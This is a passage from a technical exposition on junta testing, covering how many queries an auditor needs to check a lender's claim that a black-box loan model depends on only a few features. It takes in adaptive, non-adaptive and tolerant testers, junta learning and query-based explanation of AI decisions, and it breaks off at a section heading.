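The problem in Beame's lecture requires only on the order of k bits. *Near log-convexity of measured heat in (discrete) time and consequences* (Sağlam, 2018) uses a harder problem, in which Alice and Bob each hold a string and must decide whether the strings differ in k places. The proof compares the strings to points between which heat spreads in steps. The heat that reaches a region after k + 2 steps can't be much less than after k steps, so a short exchange of messages can't reliably distinguish k differences from k + 2. The problem requires on the order of k log k bits, and a junta tester therefore needs on the order of that many queries. At a fixed tolerance, this matches Blais's test up to a constant factor.

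Together, the lower bounds are of order k log k + 1/ε, while Blais's test takes k log k + k/ε queries. For small tolerances, the extra factor of k in the second term is unnecessary. *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (Bshouty and Haddad, 2026) gives a tester that makes O(k2ᵏ + 1/ε) queries. Part of the saving comes from a minimum on how often a relevant feature affects a k-junta's output. In a true 5-junta, reversing a relevant feature changes the output for at least one of the 16 settings of the other four, so redrawing it changes the output with probability at least 1/32. The auditor can therefore find all the relevant features of a true 5-junta with a number of queries that does not depend on ε. A final check, using on the order of 1/ε queries, then shows whether any other features matter.

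At a tolerance of 0.1%, a test like this without blocks needs at most about 7,800 queries, compared with up to 57,516 for the stage-by-stage test and about 21,000 for the version with a shared budget. But the auditor now rejects as soon as the final check finds any change, because all of a 5-junta's features would probably have been found by then. The test can therefore wrongly reject a 5-junta, so a rejection no longer proves that the model depends on more than five features.

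### Sending the audit as one batch

The adaptive test requires many exchanges with the lender, who might prefer to receive one file of inputs and return one file of outputs. Chen, Servedio and colleagues (2017) note in *Settling the query complexity of non-adaptive junta testing* that a non-adaptive tester can also run all its queries in parallel, which may make it preferable when each output takes a long time to compute. But an auditor who writes the whole file in advance doesn't yet know which features to keep fixed in the second stage or which hybrids to submit.

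The simplest non-adaptive test, from Fischer, Kindler and colleagues, divides the features at random into about k² blocks and runs the independence test on each block. It accepts if at most k blocks show a change. According to Blais's 2010 survey, the test takes about k⁴/ε queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Fischer, Kindler and colleagues reduced the number to about k²/ε by testing combinations of blocks, and conjectured that no non-adaptive test could do better.

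Blais's *Improved Bounds for Testing Juntas* (2008) disproved the conjecture with a test that makes about k^(3/2)/ε queries. One part of the test looks for k + 1 features with substantial influence. Another part estimates how many features matter by redrawing the values in random sets of features, each of which includes any given feature with probability 1/k. If k = 5, such a set misses all the features that matter 33% of the time when there are exactly five of them, and 11% of the time when there are ten. Because the second part only estimates the number, the test has two-sided error.

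Chen and colleagues proved that this number of queries is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. In their hard examples, one group of features selects one of many unrelated rules, and each rule uses a few features from a second group. The auditor must determine whether the second group is slightly too large. Two queries that differ in many features almost always lead to different rules, so comparing their outputs reveals nothing. The auditor can learn only from inputs that differ in a few features, and needs many queries for each feature before concluding that it doesn't matter.

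Servedio and colleagues gave the first proof that adaptive junta testers can use fewer queries than non-adaptive ones. They explain the advantage with Chockler and Gutfreund's random models. An adaptive auditor varies one feature at a time and moves on as soon as the output changes, which takes an average of two pairs of inputs per feature. An auditor who fixes the queries in advance has to include extra pairs for every feature, because some features will need more than the average and the auditor can't tell which.

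When all inputs count equally, the two kinds of test therefore differ by a factor of about √k, or ten for k = 100. If the test must work for an unknown distribution of inputs, the number of queries a non-adaptive tester needs grows exponentially with k, according to *Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2018).

For small k, constant factors matter more than a factor of √k. With the constants in Blais's paper, which keep the proof simple, his non-adaptive test would make billions of queries for the loan model. A cruder test needs far fewer. The auditor queries pairs of inputs, making the second input in each pair by copying the first and redrawing each feature with probability 1/6. After collecting all the outputs, the auditor looks for a set of five features such that every pair with different outputs differs in at least one of them, and accepts if such a set exists. The relevant features of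 a 5-junta always form such a set, so the error is one-sided.

Suppose the model is more than 1% away from every 5-junta, and consider any five features. The auditor redraws none of them with probability (5/6)⁵, or about 40%. Redrawing all the other 995 would change the output with probability above 1%. Redrawing a random sixth of those changes it with at least a sixth of that probability, because six such steps can make up the full redraw. Each pair therefore has at least a 0.067% chance of ruling out these five features as the explanation. To rule out all 8.25 trillion sets of five with 95% confidence, the auditor needs ln(8.25 × 10¹²/0.05)/0.00067, or about 48,900 pairs. That is about 98,000 queries, 17 times the maximum for the adaptive test.

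If the lender accepts several files, most of these extra queries become unnecessary. The auditor can put a stage's 479 pairs into one file. When a pair's outputs differ, a binary search between its two inputs would take up to ten more exchanges. To avoid these, the auditor can send a second file with every step on a path from one input to the other, changing one feature at a time. The path typically has about 500 steps, one for each feature in which the inputs differ. The output changes somewhere along the path, between two neighbouring inputs that differ in a single relevant feature. Even if all six stages run to their full length, the audit takes twelve exchanges and about 8,700 queries.

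## Can queries also reveal which features matter and what rule they follow?

Besides checking the lender's claim, an auditor may want to know which five features matter and how the model combines them. Each further answer takes more queries. The number of queries needed to decide whether at most k features matter need not grow with the total number of features. Naming the five takes at least 43 yes/no outputs for the loan model, as explained earlier. Finding the rule as well takes at least 75, because any five features allow 2³² rules and each output can at best halve the remaining possibilities.

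### Finding the features and filling in the table

The standard method comes from *Learning in the Presence of Finitely or Infinitely Many Irrelevant Attributes* (Blum, Hellerstein and Littlestone, 1991). As Blais describes it, the learner makes on the order of k log n + k/ε + 2ᵏ queries to a k-junta and returns a k-junta that is probably ε-close to it. It first finds the relevant features with random pairs and binary searches, as the adaptive junta test does. It then queries every combination of those features' values, which gives the model's rule as a table. A junta test skips this second step because it only has to check that the listed features determine the output.

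Ignoring constant factors, the three terms for n = 1,000 and a 1% tolerance are:

| Term | What the queries do | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k log₂ n | binary searches | 50 | 200 |
| k/ε | random pairs | 500 | 2,000 |
| 2ᵏ | fill in the table | 32 | 1,048,576 |

Filling in the table takes more queries than everything else from k = 11 onwards, or from k = 14 at a tolerance of 0.1%. The adaptive junta test would identify the features of a 20-junta with at most 25,620 queries, but the auditor would need about a million more to write down the rule.

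For some rules, the million queries are unavoidable. Bshouty and Costa (2017) point out in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries* that even a rule that requires a yes on 20 particular features takes about 2²⁰ queries to learn exactly. Until the auditor queries the one combination that the model approves, the model appears to deny everyone. A 1% tolerance makes this rule easy to learn, because "the model denies everyone" is then accurate enough. The tolerance hardly helps if the rule has no pattern. The auditor can only guess the combinations not yet queried and gets half of them wrong, so reaching 99% accuracy requires querying 98% of the table.

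Learning also requires more queries when they are fixed in advance. Bshouty and Costa show that the query count then includes a term of 2ᵏ log n instead of k log n. For every set of five features, the file of inputs must contain all 32 combinations of their values, since the model might approve only the missing one. By their calculation, 1,141 random inputs meet this requirement for the loan model with 95% probability.

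If the loan model is only close to a 5-junta, a single query per combination may hit an exception. Suppose the model is within 1% of some rule on the five listed features. All the exceptions could fall on one of the 32 combinations and make up 32% of its inputs. The auditor can query each combination 31 times with random values for the other features and record the majority output. This takes 992 queries and gets the whole table right with more than 95% probability.

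Checking a rule takes far fewer queries than finding it. If the rule disagrees with the model on at least 1% of inputs, testing 299 random inputs will reveal a disagreement with at least 95% probability, however many features the rule uses. If a lender discloses a 20-feature rule, the auditor can therefore check it without the million queries needed to find it.

### When nobody has stated how many features matter

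The doubling procedure described earlier raises k until the junta test accepts, which gives an estimate k̂. According to Blais, the model is then guaranteed to be ε-close to a k̂-junta and not to be an ℓ-junta for any ℓ below k̂/2.

Reaching k = 8 takes four runs and at most about 18,100 queries, less than twice the maximum for the last run alone. Each run could accept wrongly, so an auditor who wants 95% confidence overall has to divide the allowed 5% chance of error among the four runs.

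One guarantee concerns exact dependence and the other closeness, so together they do not bound a single quantity. Suppose a model approves if feature 1 is yes, or if seven other features are all yes. It has eight relevant features, but following feature 1 alone gives the wrong decision on only 0.39% of inputs. With 5% error allowed in each run, the procedure reports 8 about three times in four and otherwise reports 1, 2 or 4, and both guarantees hold whichever number it reports.

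An auditor who names the features can avoid doubling by running the test once with no limit on the list's length and using the final length as the estimate. To keep the total error below 5% without knowing k, the auditor can allow an error of 5%/((j + 1)(j + 2)) at the stage with j features on the list. A model with five strong features then passes after 674 unchanged pairs in the last stage instead of 479. Doubling is still useful for the version that groups features into blocks, because the auditor has to choose the number of blocks before starting and that number depends on k.

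### Testing the form of the rule without naming the features

A lender may also claim that its rule has a simple form, such as:

- a decision tree, which asks about one feature at a time and chooses the next question according to the answer;
- a DNF formula, which approves if the applicant meets at least one of s lists of conditions, called terms;
- a sparse polynomial over two elements, which approves if an odd number of s terms are satisfied, where each term requires certain features to be yes.

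For k = 5, the auditor can fill in the table and use it to check whether a small tree or formula gives the same decisions. For a rule on 20 features the table is too large, but the auditor can still test the claim. *Testing for Concise Representations* (Diakonikolas, Lee and colleagues, 2007) introduced a method called testing by implicit learning, in which the number of queries is polynomial in s/ε and does not depend on n.

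The method works because simple rules are close to juntas. A decision tree of size s uses at most s features. A DNF formula with s terms may use any number of features, but a long term rarely holds. In a formula with three terms, for example, each term with nine or more conditions holds for at most 1 input in 512, so deleting all such terms changes the decision on at most 0.59% of inputs. The remaining terms have at most eight conditions each, so they use at most 24 features. In general, deleting every term with more than log₂(s/τ) conditions changes the decision on at most a fraction τ of inputs and leaves at most s log₂(s/τ) features.

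The test then has three steps:

1. Divide the features at random into blocks and use a junta test to find the blocks that contain relevant features. Reject if there are too many.
2. Choose half of all the blocks at random, set every feature in them to yes and every other feature to no, and query the model. Repeat to collect examples.
3. Compare the examples with every rule of the claimed form, and accept if one of them fits closely enough.

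In step 2, the auditor doesn't know which feature in a block matters, but all the features in the block have the same value. The auditor therefore knows the values of the relevant features and the resulting decision, and can learn the rule without knowing which features it uses.

The number of examples needed in step 3 grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. There are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible rules on 20 features, but at most 160²⁰ decision trees of size 20. Singling out one of these trees takes about 146 yes/no answers, while singling out one of all possible rules takes about a million. This is why the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to s instead of exponentially.

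*Efficient Sample Extractors for Juntas with Applications* (Chakraborty, García-Soriano and Matsliah, 2011) showed that one query per example is enough, even if the model is only very close to a junta. The 2007 method needed at least on the order of k queries per example, because it tested each block separately to find the value of its relevant feature. The improvement gives a bound of O(s/ε² · polylog(s/ε)) queries for decision trees, DNF formulas and sparse polynomials, where polylog means a power of the logarithm. *Almost Optimal Testers for Concise Representations* (Bshouty, 2019) reduced this to about s/ε for trees and DNF formulas. For s = 20 and a 1% tolerance, the bound fell from 1.6 billion queries in 2007 to 200,000 in 2011 and 2,000 in 2019, ignoring constants and logarithms.

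Those factors are too large to ignore for the loan model. The 2011 proof requires the simplified rule to be extremely close to the original, so the simplification can delete only very long terms. With the proof's constants, even a three-term formula may keep about 880 features, and comparing all the candidate formulas would take tens of millions of queries. Because the loan model has only 1,000 features, an auditor can instead identify each relevant one with ten extra queries and fit a tree or formula to those features.

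Computing time is another obstacle. Trying every decision tree of size 20 would involve about 10⁴⁴ candidates. *Efficiently Testing Sparse GF(2) Polynomials* (2008) avoids such a search for sparse polynomials, and Bshouty does so for several other classes. His tests for decision trees and general DNF formulas still take exponential time.

Bshouty and Haddad reduce the number of queries further when the tolerance is small. They save queries when checking that the learned rule also holds on ordinary inputs, in which the features of a block have different values. To apply the rule to such an input, the auditor has to find the value of each relevant feature without knowing which feature it is. For each block, the junta test has already found a setting of the features outside the block at which the block affects the output. If the block has one relevant feature, the auditor can find its value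 by copying the block's values from the ordinary input into that setting and querying the model. This takes at least one query per block for every input checked.

Bshouty and Haddad draw only a few random inputs and add them together feature by feature in every possible combination, where two yeses make a no. The values of the unnamed features add up in the same way, so the auditor only has to find those values for the original inputs. Eleven inputs give 2,047 combinations, enough to detect a 1% disagreement with 95% probability.

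None of these tests is very informative about a model that approves very few inputs. If it approves fewer than 1% of them, it is within the tolerance of denying everyone, which is the simplest rule. *Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the number of inputs on which two rules disagree by the number the model approves. The distance between the earlier model that requires seven yeses and denying everyone is 0.78% on the usual measure but 100% on this one. The auditor must also be able to draw random approved inputs, because queries alone would rarely find any. Testing k-juntas then takes about k/ε queries and samples, nearly the same as on the usual measure, and testing decision trees of size k takes about k²/ε. *DNF formulas are efficiently testable with relative error* extends the approach to DNF formulas with s terms,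 using a number of queries and samples polynomial in s and 1/ε.

### Explaining the decisions of AI systems

Researchers have also used junta learning to explain the decisions of systems that users can run but not inspect. In *Explaining AI Decisions Using Efficient Methods for Learning Sparse Boolean Formulae* (Jha, Sahai and colleagues, 2018), a user asks why a system made a decision and supplies a list of yes/no facts that might explain it. The method runs the system on inputs with different combinations of these facts and records whether the decision still occurs. It then looks for a formula that explains the decision using only a few of the facts.

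The main algorithm of Jha and colleagues finds relevant facts by binary search. It assumes that at most k facts matter and that the rest have no effect at all, so its bound, O(2²ᵏ ln(n/(1 − κ))) queries at confidence κ, has no tolerance term. For five facts out of 1,000 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 10,100 queries, ignoring constant factors. The bound of Bshouty and Costa for the same task gives about 190. Much of the difference arises because the first algorithm continues separately with each fact it finds set to yes and to no, so the number of searches can double with every fact. The junta test avoids this doubling by giving the listed features new random values in each pair.

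Jha and colleagues also propose a random walk that changes at most one fact per step, and state that the number of queries it needs grows only with the logarithm of n. This can't be right for the walk they describe. If a single fact out of 1,000 determines the decision, each step changes that fact with probability 1/2,000, so finding it takes 2,000 steps on average, but their formula gives about 40 at 95% confidence. The proof doesn't account for the many steps that change irrelevant facts.

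In their experiments, the explanations involved very few facts:

- A route planner worked on a grid map with 177 obstacles. For each of three questions about why its path avoided an area, the method named two obstacles, after 45 to 57 runs with binary search and 37 to 65 with the random walk.
- Four robots swapped destinations as doors opened and closed. Seven runs traced one robot's final position to a door closing at the third time step, and six runs explained another's.
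- An image classifier mistook a handwritten 4 for a 9. Finding the responsible blocks of pixels by binary search took 112 seconds at 80% confidence and 510 seconds at 99%.

The two obstacles in the route planner's explanation are meant to be sufficient for the decision but not necessary, since other obstacles might produce it too. Because the algorithm seeks only sufficient conditions, it can follow just one value of each fact it finds, which saves runs. Jha and colleagues do not report how often the explanations hold on new inputs. They note that the method needs a list containing all the relevant facts and doesn't yet handle systems whose outputs vary at random.

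In a later presentation, *TrinityAI*, Jha and Lincoln ask whether an applicant's race influenced a loan decision, but they give results only for route planning and robot exploration. The method in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) also queries the model, and it explains a single decision by building only one path of a decision tree. The more recent tool *BoolXAI* also produces short formulas, with operators such as "at least three of these", but it trains them on data as standalone classifiers. An auditor could use such a formula as a candidate description of the loan model and check it with 299 queries.

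## What if the model depends on few features only approximately?

A trained model rarely has exactly five relevant features. Training tends to leave small weights on many features, so a model may follow a five-feature rule on nearly every input but depart from it on a few. The exact junta test often rejects such a model, even if the auditor would tolerate far more exceptions.

Suppose the loan model follows a rule on five strong features, except on a fixed, random 0.1% of inputs, where it gives the opposite decision. The model is 0.1% away from a 5-junta, a tenth of the auditor's 1% tolerance. The adaptive test soon lists the five features. In its last stage, the auditor compares up to 479 pairs of inputs, keeping the five features the same within each pair and redrawing the other 995. The rule gives both inputs in a pair the same output, so the model's outputs differ only if exactly one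 of the two inputs is an exception. This has probability 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or 0.2%. All 479 pairs agree with probability 0.998⁴⁷⁹, or 38%, so the auditor sees a change with probability 62%.

A binary search then starts between the exception and the other input. Nearly all the hybrids follow the rule, so the search moves toward the exception and ends at an input that differs from it in one feature. This gives the auditor a sixth relevant feature, so the test rejects the model. The proof is correct, but it relies on an exception that the auditor meant to overlook.

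| Share of inputs that are exceptions | Probability that the last stage sees a change |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 62% |
| 0.5% | 99% |

The last stage passes such a model 95% of the time only if the exceptions make up no more than about 0.005% of inputs, or 1/200 of the tolerance.

### Accepting models that are merely close

Michal Parnas, Dana Ron and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced tolerant testing to deal with this problem. A tolerant tester has two thresholds, ε₁ < ε₂. With probability at least 2/3, it must accept if the model is ε₁-close to some k-junta and reject if the model is ε₂-far from every k-junta. Between the thresholds it may do either. An ordinary tester is the special case ε₁ = 0. For the loan model, the auditor might choose ε₁ = 0.1% and ε₂ = 1%.

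Tolerant testing is essentially the same task as estimating the model's distance from the nearest k-junta. With an estimate accurate to within half the gap between the thresholds, here 0.45 percentage points, the auditor can distinguish a model below the lower threshold from one above the upper threshold. Conversely, the auditor can narrow down the distance by running a tolerant tester with different thresholds.

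Once we tolerate exceptions, a rejection can no longer be a proof. With ε₁ = 0.1%, the model may have about 10²⁹⁸ exceptions, so every output the auditor has seen could be one of them. Whatever the outputs are, some model within 0.1% of a 5-junta would have produced them. A tolerant tester therefore has to rely on statistical evidence both to accept and to reject.

### A tolerant test for the loan model

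If the rule uses only five features and the model departs from it on only 0.1% of inputs, the auditor can repair the exact test with little extra work. As noted earlier, reversing a relevant feature of a 5-junta changes the decision on at least one input in 16, or 6.25%. The exceptions can lower this by at most 0.2 percentage points. Reversing a feature that the rule ignores changes the model's decision on at most 0.2% of inputs.

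Whenever a binary search finds a feature, the auditor can therefore reverse that feature in 150 random inputs and keep it on the list only if the decision changes at least three times. This check takes 300 queries and has at most a 0.5% chance of wrongly dropping a feature of the rule or wrongly keeping another feature. The listing ends when five features have passed the check or the searches find no more.

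In the last stage, the auditor redraws the unlisted features in 1,200 new pairs and accepts if the decision changes in at most six of them. If the list contains all the rule's features, the decision changes in each pair with probability at most 0.2%, and the auditor wrongly rejects about 1.2% of the time. If the model is more than 1% away from every 5-junta, the decision changes in each pair with probability above 1%, whatever features are on the list, and the auditor wrongly accepts less than 5% of the time. For the earlier rule that approves anyone with at least three yeses among five features, the audit takes about 4,000 queries, compared with about 1,040 for the exact test on a model without exceptions.

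The repair works because the exceptions are much rarer than the inputs on which the rule's weakest feature matters, which is not guaranteed for larger k. A relevant feature of a 20-junta may change the rule's decision on as few as 1 input in 524,288, and exceptions on 0.1% of inputs hide such a feature. The auditor could safely ignore one feature this weak, but several weak features can matter a lot together, as the 64 address features in an earlier example do. The auditor therefore has to judge whole sets of features.

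### Why trying every set costs so much

The obvious method is to take every set of k features, estimate the influence of all the other features, and accept if that influence is small for at least one set. Blais, Canonne and colleagues (2016), in *Tolerant Junta Testing and the Connection to Submodular Optimization and Function Isomorphism*, start from a version of this method. They group the features into random blocks, as in the exact test, using a constant multiple of k² blocks, and then consider every union of k blocks. Querying each union separately takes about 2^(k log k)/ε queries in total. For k = 20 and 400 blocks, there are about 3 × 10³³ unions.

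Reusing the same queries for many sets reduces the number of queries, but the number is still exponential in k if the test has to tolerate a fixed fraction of ε. A pair of inputs helps judge a set of k blocks only if the two inputs agree on all k. If the auditor redraws each block with probability ρ, this happens with probability (1 − ρ)ᵏ, which is about one in a million for ρ = 1/2 and k = 20. A smaller ρ makes agreement more likely, but the auditor then redraws only a small part of the remaining features for each pair and may see too few changes in the model's decisions to tell a real dependence from exceptions.

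Blais and colleagues turn this into a trade-off. Their test accepts models that are within ρε/16 of a k-junta, rejects models that are ε-far from every k-junta, and makes on the order of k log k / (ερ(1 − ρ)ᵏ) queries. Ignoring the constant factor, at ε = 1% this gives:

| k | ρ | Exceptions the test must tolerate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/5 | 0.0125% | 12,000 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0.031% | 52,000 |
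| 20 | 1/20 | 0.003% | 330,000 |
| 20 | 1/2 | 0.031% | 13 billion |

None of these settings guarantees that a model with 0.1% exceptions passes. With ρ = 1/2, the auditor would have to raise ε to 3.2% to guarantee that.

The factor of 16 arises partly because the test measures influence, which can be up to twice the distance. In 2019, De, Mossel and Neeman showed how to handle any two thresholds, however close, with a number of queries that grows as 2ᵏ times a polynomial in k and 1/(ε₂ − ε₁).

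### Judging many sets from one neighbourhood

*Junta Distance Approximation with Sub-Exponential Queries* (Iyer, Tal and Whitmeyer, 2021) reduces the exponent from k to about √k. Its adaptive tester draws candidate features in groups of √k instead of one at a time, so it can assemble the set in about √k rounds. *Optimal Non-Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing via Local Estimators* (Nadimpalli and Patel, 2024) achieves the same exponent with queries that the auditor can submit in a single batch.

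Their method estimates distances directly. As explained earlier, if a model approves a share p of the inputs with a given setting of the candidate features, the best rule on those features errs on a share min(p, 1 − p) of them. If we write approve as 1 and deny as −1, this share equals (1 − |m|)/2, where m is the model's average output on those inputs. The auditor must therefore estimate |m| for typical settings of the features in each candidate set.

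Suppose there are 2k features. The auditor picks a random input y and queries every input that differs from y in at most r features. For any candidate set, many of these inputs differ from y only outside that set. The auditor can therefore use the same queries for every candidate set, provided that outputs this close to y give a good estimate of the average over all settings of the features outside that set.

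If r is too small, they are not. For example, a model that approves if most of 10,000 features are yes has an average output of about zero. The number of yeses in a random input typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, so for five in six random inputs, no change to ten features reverses the decision. The auditor then sees the same output everywhere nearby and can't distinguish this model from one that approves everyone. In general, r must be at least on the order of the square root of the number of features averaged over.

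Nadimpalli and Patel prove that a neighbourhood of this size is also sufficient. They combine the model's outputs in the neighbourhood using weights from polynomials that are 0 at 0 and almost 1 at every whole number from 1 to N. A degree of about √N is enough for such a polynomial. Mathematicians had earlier used these polynomials to estimate the size of a union of many sets from the sizes of intersections of only a few sets at a time. For models with many more than 2k features, Nadimpalli and Patel first narrow the search to a number of features polynomial in k, then smooth the model by averaging its outputs over small random changes to the input.

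The tester makes about 2 to the power of √(k log(1/ε)) queries, where ε is the accuracy of the distance estimate, with further logarithmic factors in the exponent. These factors matter, since for k = 100, 2 to the power of √k is only 1,024, but about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ inputs differ from a given one in at most 10 of 200 features. The computing time is still exponential in k, because the auditor compares all the candidate sets after collecting the outputs.

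No non-adaptive tester can do much better. Chen, De and colleagues (2023), in *Mildly Exponential Lower Bounds on Tolerant Testers for Monotonicity, Unateness, and Juntas*, proved that such a tester needs at least 2^(c√k) queries, for some constant c > 0, even to tell models within 10% of a k-junta from models more than 20% away. In their hard examples, as in those for exact non-adaptive testing, one group of features selects a rule on a second group. The rules of close and far models look identical on any small neighbourhood, so the auditor needs two inputs that agree on the whole first group and differ in many features of the second. An auditor who fixes the queries in advance doesn't know how the features are divided, so two inputs that differ in many features almost certainly differ somewhere in the first group. Nadimpalli and Patel extended this bound to other accuracies, where it matches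 their tester up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

### What adaptive queries can save

Adaptive testers can do better. Tal and Yuan (2026) report in *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing* that the best one takes about 2 to the power of k^(1/3) queries when the gap between the thresholds is fixed. This tester dates from 2025 and came from a link to a machine learning problem called agnostic learning of conjunctions. A conjunction is a rule that approves if certain features are all yes. Learning one agnostically means finding a rule that predicts a set of data almost as well as the best conjunction, even if no conjunction predicts it perfectly. Both problems involve finding an unknown set of features that explains most of the outputs but not all of them.

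Both problems also had a square root in the exponent for the same reason. The fastest published algorithm for learning conjunctions on n features took about 2^(√n) time, because it approximated conjunctions with polynomials of degree about √n. The new algorithm reduces the exponent to n^(1/3). We can see how such a saving is possible from the applicants whom the best conjunction approves. If one of them has a no on some feature, that feature cannot be part of the conjunction.

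- Suppose many of these applicants have at least n^(2/3) noes. A learner who draws a random applicant and guesses correctly that the conjunction approves them can discard all those features at once. About n^(1/3) correct guesses in a row are enough to discard every feature that is not in the conjunction.
- Suppose almost all of them have fewer noes than that. The learner can then predict a denial for everyone with more noes. For the remaining applicants, at most n^(2/3) conditions can fail, so a polynomial of degree about n^(1/3) is enough.

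The adaptive junta tester builds on ideas from this learner. It uses fewer queries than any non-adaptive tester can, so adaptivity helps in tolerant testing as it does in exact testing.

### A minimum for adaptive testers

*New Lower Bounds for Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing*, by Chen and Patel, gives the main lower bound for adaptive testers. The proof extends the comparison of random models that Chockler and Gutfreund used for exact testing. Both kinds of model have k + ℓ features. In the first, a coin toss sets the output for every combination of features. The second has a hidden set of ℓ features, chosen at random. For each setting of the other k features, coin tosses set the outputs for the 2^ℓ combinations of the hidden features, subject to the number of approvals being odd.

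This condition brings the model slightly closer to a k-junta. When ℓ = 2, each setting of the other k features covers four inputs. A rule that ignores the hidden features must give all four the same output, and does best by following the majority. With unrestricted coin tosses, the four outputs split two against two in 6 cases out of 16, and the rule is then wrong on half the inputs. Its average error over all 16 cases is 31.25%. With an odd number of approvals, the split is always three against one, so the error is 25%. The difference shrinks as the hidden set grows, from 6.25 percentage points for two hidden features to 1.95 for three and 0.65 for four.

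The auditor can hardly detect the condition, because any three of the four outputs are still independent coin tosses. To learn anything, the auditor must query all 2^ℓ combinations of the hidden features for some setting of the others. These queries include two inputs that differ in exactly the hidden features. For k = 100 and ℓ = 4, there are 4.6 million possible hidden sets. With 600 queries, the auditor has fewer than 180,000 pairs of inputs, and each pair fits at most one hidden set, so the chance of including the right pair is below 4%. Choosing the queries adaptively doesn't help, because until the auditor finds such a pair, every output is a coin toss and can't help the auditor choose the next query.

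The number of queries therefore grows roughly as k^(ℓ/2). The gap between the two kinds of model shrinks exponentially with ℓ, so a tester for a small gap must work even when the hidden set is large. This gives a lower bound of k^(c·log(1/(ε₂ − ε₁))) queries, where c is a constant. Chen and Patel add features that switch between coin tosses and mostly constant outputs, so they can set both thresholds anywhere between 1% and 49%.

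If the gap is 1/k, the bound is k to the power of a constant times log k, which grows faster than any polynomial. Exact testing takes only about k/ε queries, so this was the first proof that tolerant adaptive testing of a natural property of yes/no functions can be harder than exact testing by more than a polynomial factor. For a fixed gap, the bound is only polynomial in k. According to Tal and Yuan, as of June 2026 no one had found a tester whose query count has an exponent below k^(1/3), or proved that the count must grow faster than any polynomial, even for thresholds as far apart as 1% and 49%.

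Quantum testers, which can submit many inputs in superposition, need far fewer queries in at least some cases. Tal and Yuan prove that, for certain pairs of thresholds just below 50%, a quantum tester needs only polynomially many queries in k, while every classical tester needs at least k to the power of a constant times log k.

### Allowing more features in the certificate

An auditor can avoid the exponential number of queries by settling for a weaker conclusion. The test still has to accept models close to a k-junta, but it only has to reject models that are far from every rule on k′ features, where k′ is larger than k. It may accept or reject models in between.

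Iyer and colleagues give such a test with polynomially many queries. For any γ and ε, it accepts models that are γ-close to a k-junta and rejects models that are (γ + ε)-far from every junta on k′ features, where k′ is a constant times k/ε². The test works as follows:

1. Narrow the search to a number of features polynomial in k and 1/ε. For each of them, the auditor obtains a procedure that reads off the feature's value in any input, without learning which feature it is.
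2. Give each of these features a score, called its normalised influence.
3. Draw one feature at random, with probability proportional to its score, and add it to a list.
4. Fix the listed features at random values, recalculate the scores of the others, and draw again until the list has k′ features.
5. Estimate the distance between the model and the best rule on the listed features, and accept if it is small enough.

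The score comes from writing the model as a weighted sum of parity functions, one for each group of features. With outputs written as 1 and −1, the squares of the weights add up to 1. Normalised influence divides each group's squared weight equally among its members, so the scores add up to at most 1 and can serve as probabilities. For example, if the output is the parity of three features, each of the three gets a score of 1/3.

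The scores of the best k-junta's k features add up to at least the total squared weight of all the groups made up only of these features. If the junta predicts the model well, this weight is substantial, so the draws often pick one of its features. As long as the features still missing from the list make a noticeable difference to the prediction, each draw finds one of them with probability at least ε²/30. A constant multiple of k/ε² draws is therefore enough. The list will also contain many features that the junta doesn't use, so the certificate has to allow more than k features.

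To estimate the scores, the auditor fixes a random subset of the features and measures how strongly the output depends on each remaining feature by itself. A group of s features shows up as a single feature when all but one of its members are fixed. Each member is equally likely to be the one left free, so each gets 1/s of the group's squared weight. The auditor repeats this with about half the features fixed, then three quarters, then seven eighths and so on, to detect groups of every relevant size.

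For the loan model, this certificate gives no information. With k = 5 and ε = 1%, k/ε² is 50,000, but the model has only 1,000 features, so it is always a junta on 50,000 or fewer. Even without the constant factor, k′ falls below 1,000 only if the gap ε exceeds 7 percentage points. A gap of 10 points would give 500 features and 20 points would give 125, but the constants in the proof make these numbers many times larger.

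Another, more useful test by Blais and colleagues accepts models that are within ε/16 of a k-junta and rejects models that are ε-far from every 4k-junta, again with polynomially many queries. The 4k limit does not depend on ε. The test looks for a large collection of blocks with little joint influence, using the fact that adding a block to a collection raises its influence by less if the collection is already large. Finding the best collection that leaves out exactly k blocks is still hard, but the test can efficiently find a nearly as good one that leaves out somewhat more.

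With k = 5, the certificate concerns rules on 20 features. To guarantee that a model with 0.1% exceptions will probably pass, the auditor has to set ε to 1.6%. If the model passes, the auditor may write that a model more than 1.6% away from every 20-feature rule would probably have failed. A pass is much weaker evidence about five-feature rules. A model that decides by the parity of 20 features is 50% away from every five-feature rule, but it may pass because it depends on only 20 features.

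The auditor can't avoid this by allowing only one or two extra features. Chen and Patel show that if k′ exceeds k by a fraction that shrinks towards zero as k grows, no tester can succeed with a number of queries polynomial in k and 1/(ε₂ − ε₁). For the loan model, the repaired test with 1,200 final pairs gives a stronger certificate, because it still concerns five features and a 1% tolerance. The weaker certificate becomes useful for claims about larger numbers of features, where the auditor can no longer identify each feature by its own influence. For example, an auditor checking a claim that a model depends on 20 features could certify that it is close to a rule that uses 80.

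## What if the inputs must come from real data?

The tests described so far set each feature they redraw by a coin toss, so they query the model about applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old drawing a retirement pension. The model still returns a decision, but that decision may have little to do with how it treats real applicants.

### Distance on inputs that never occur

A certificate based on coin tosses limits the share of all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs that can be exceptions. Ten billion different real applications would make up only about 10⁻²⁹¹ of those inputs. A model could therefore decide every real application by a rule with a hundred features, follow a five-feature rule everywhere else, and pass the test almost every time.

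This can happen without bad faith. An application filled in by coin tosses contains between 448 and 552 yeses 99.9% of the time. If real applicants answer yes to about 50 questions, the test never queries anything like their applications. The auditor can instead draw each feature at its real frequency, which the junta test also allows. This corrects the number of yeses but still treats the features as independent.

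A test that sets each feature by coin toss can also be too strict. *Near-Optimal Algorithm for Distribution-Free Junta Testing* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example with three yes/no features. When all eight possible inputs count equally, the function differs from every one-feature rule on at least 25% of them. But if only the four inputs with a no for the first feature occur, a one-feature rule matches the function exactly.

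### When two features always agree

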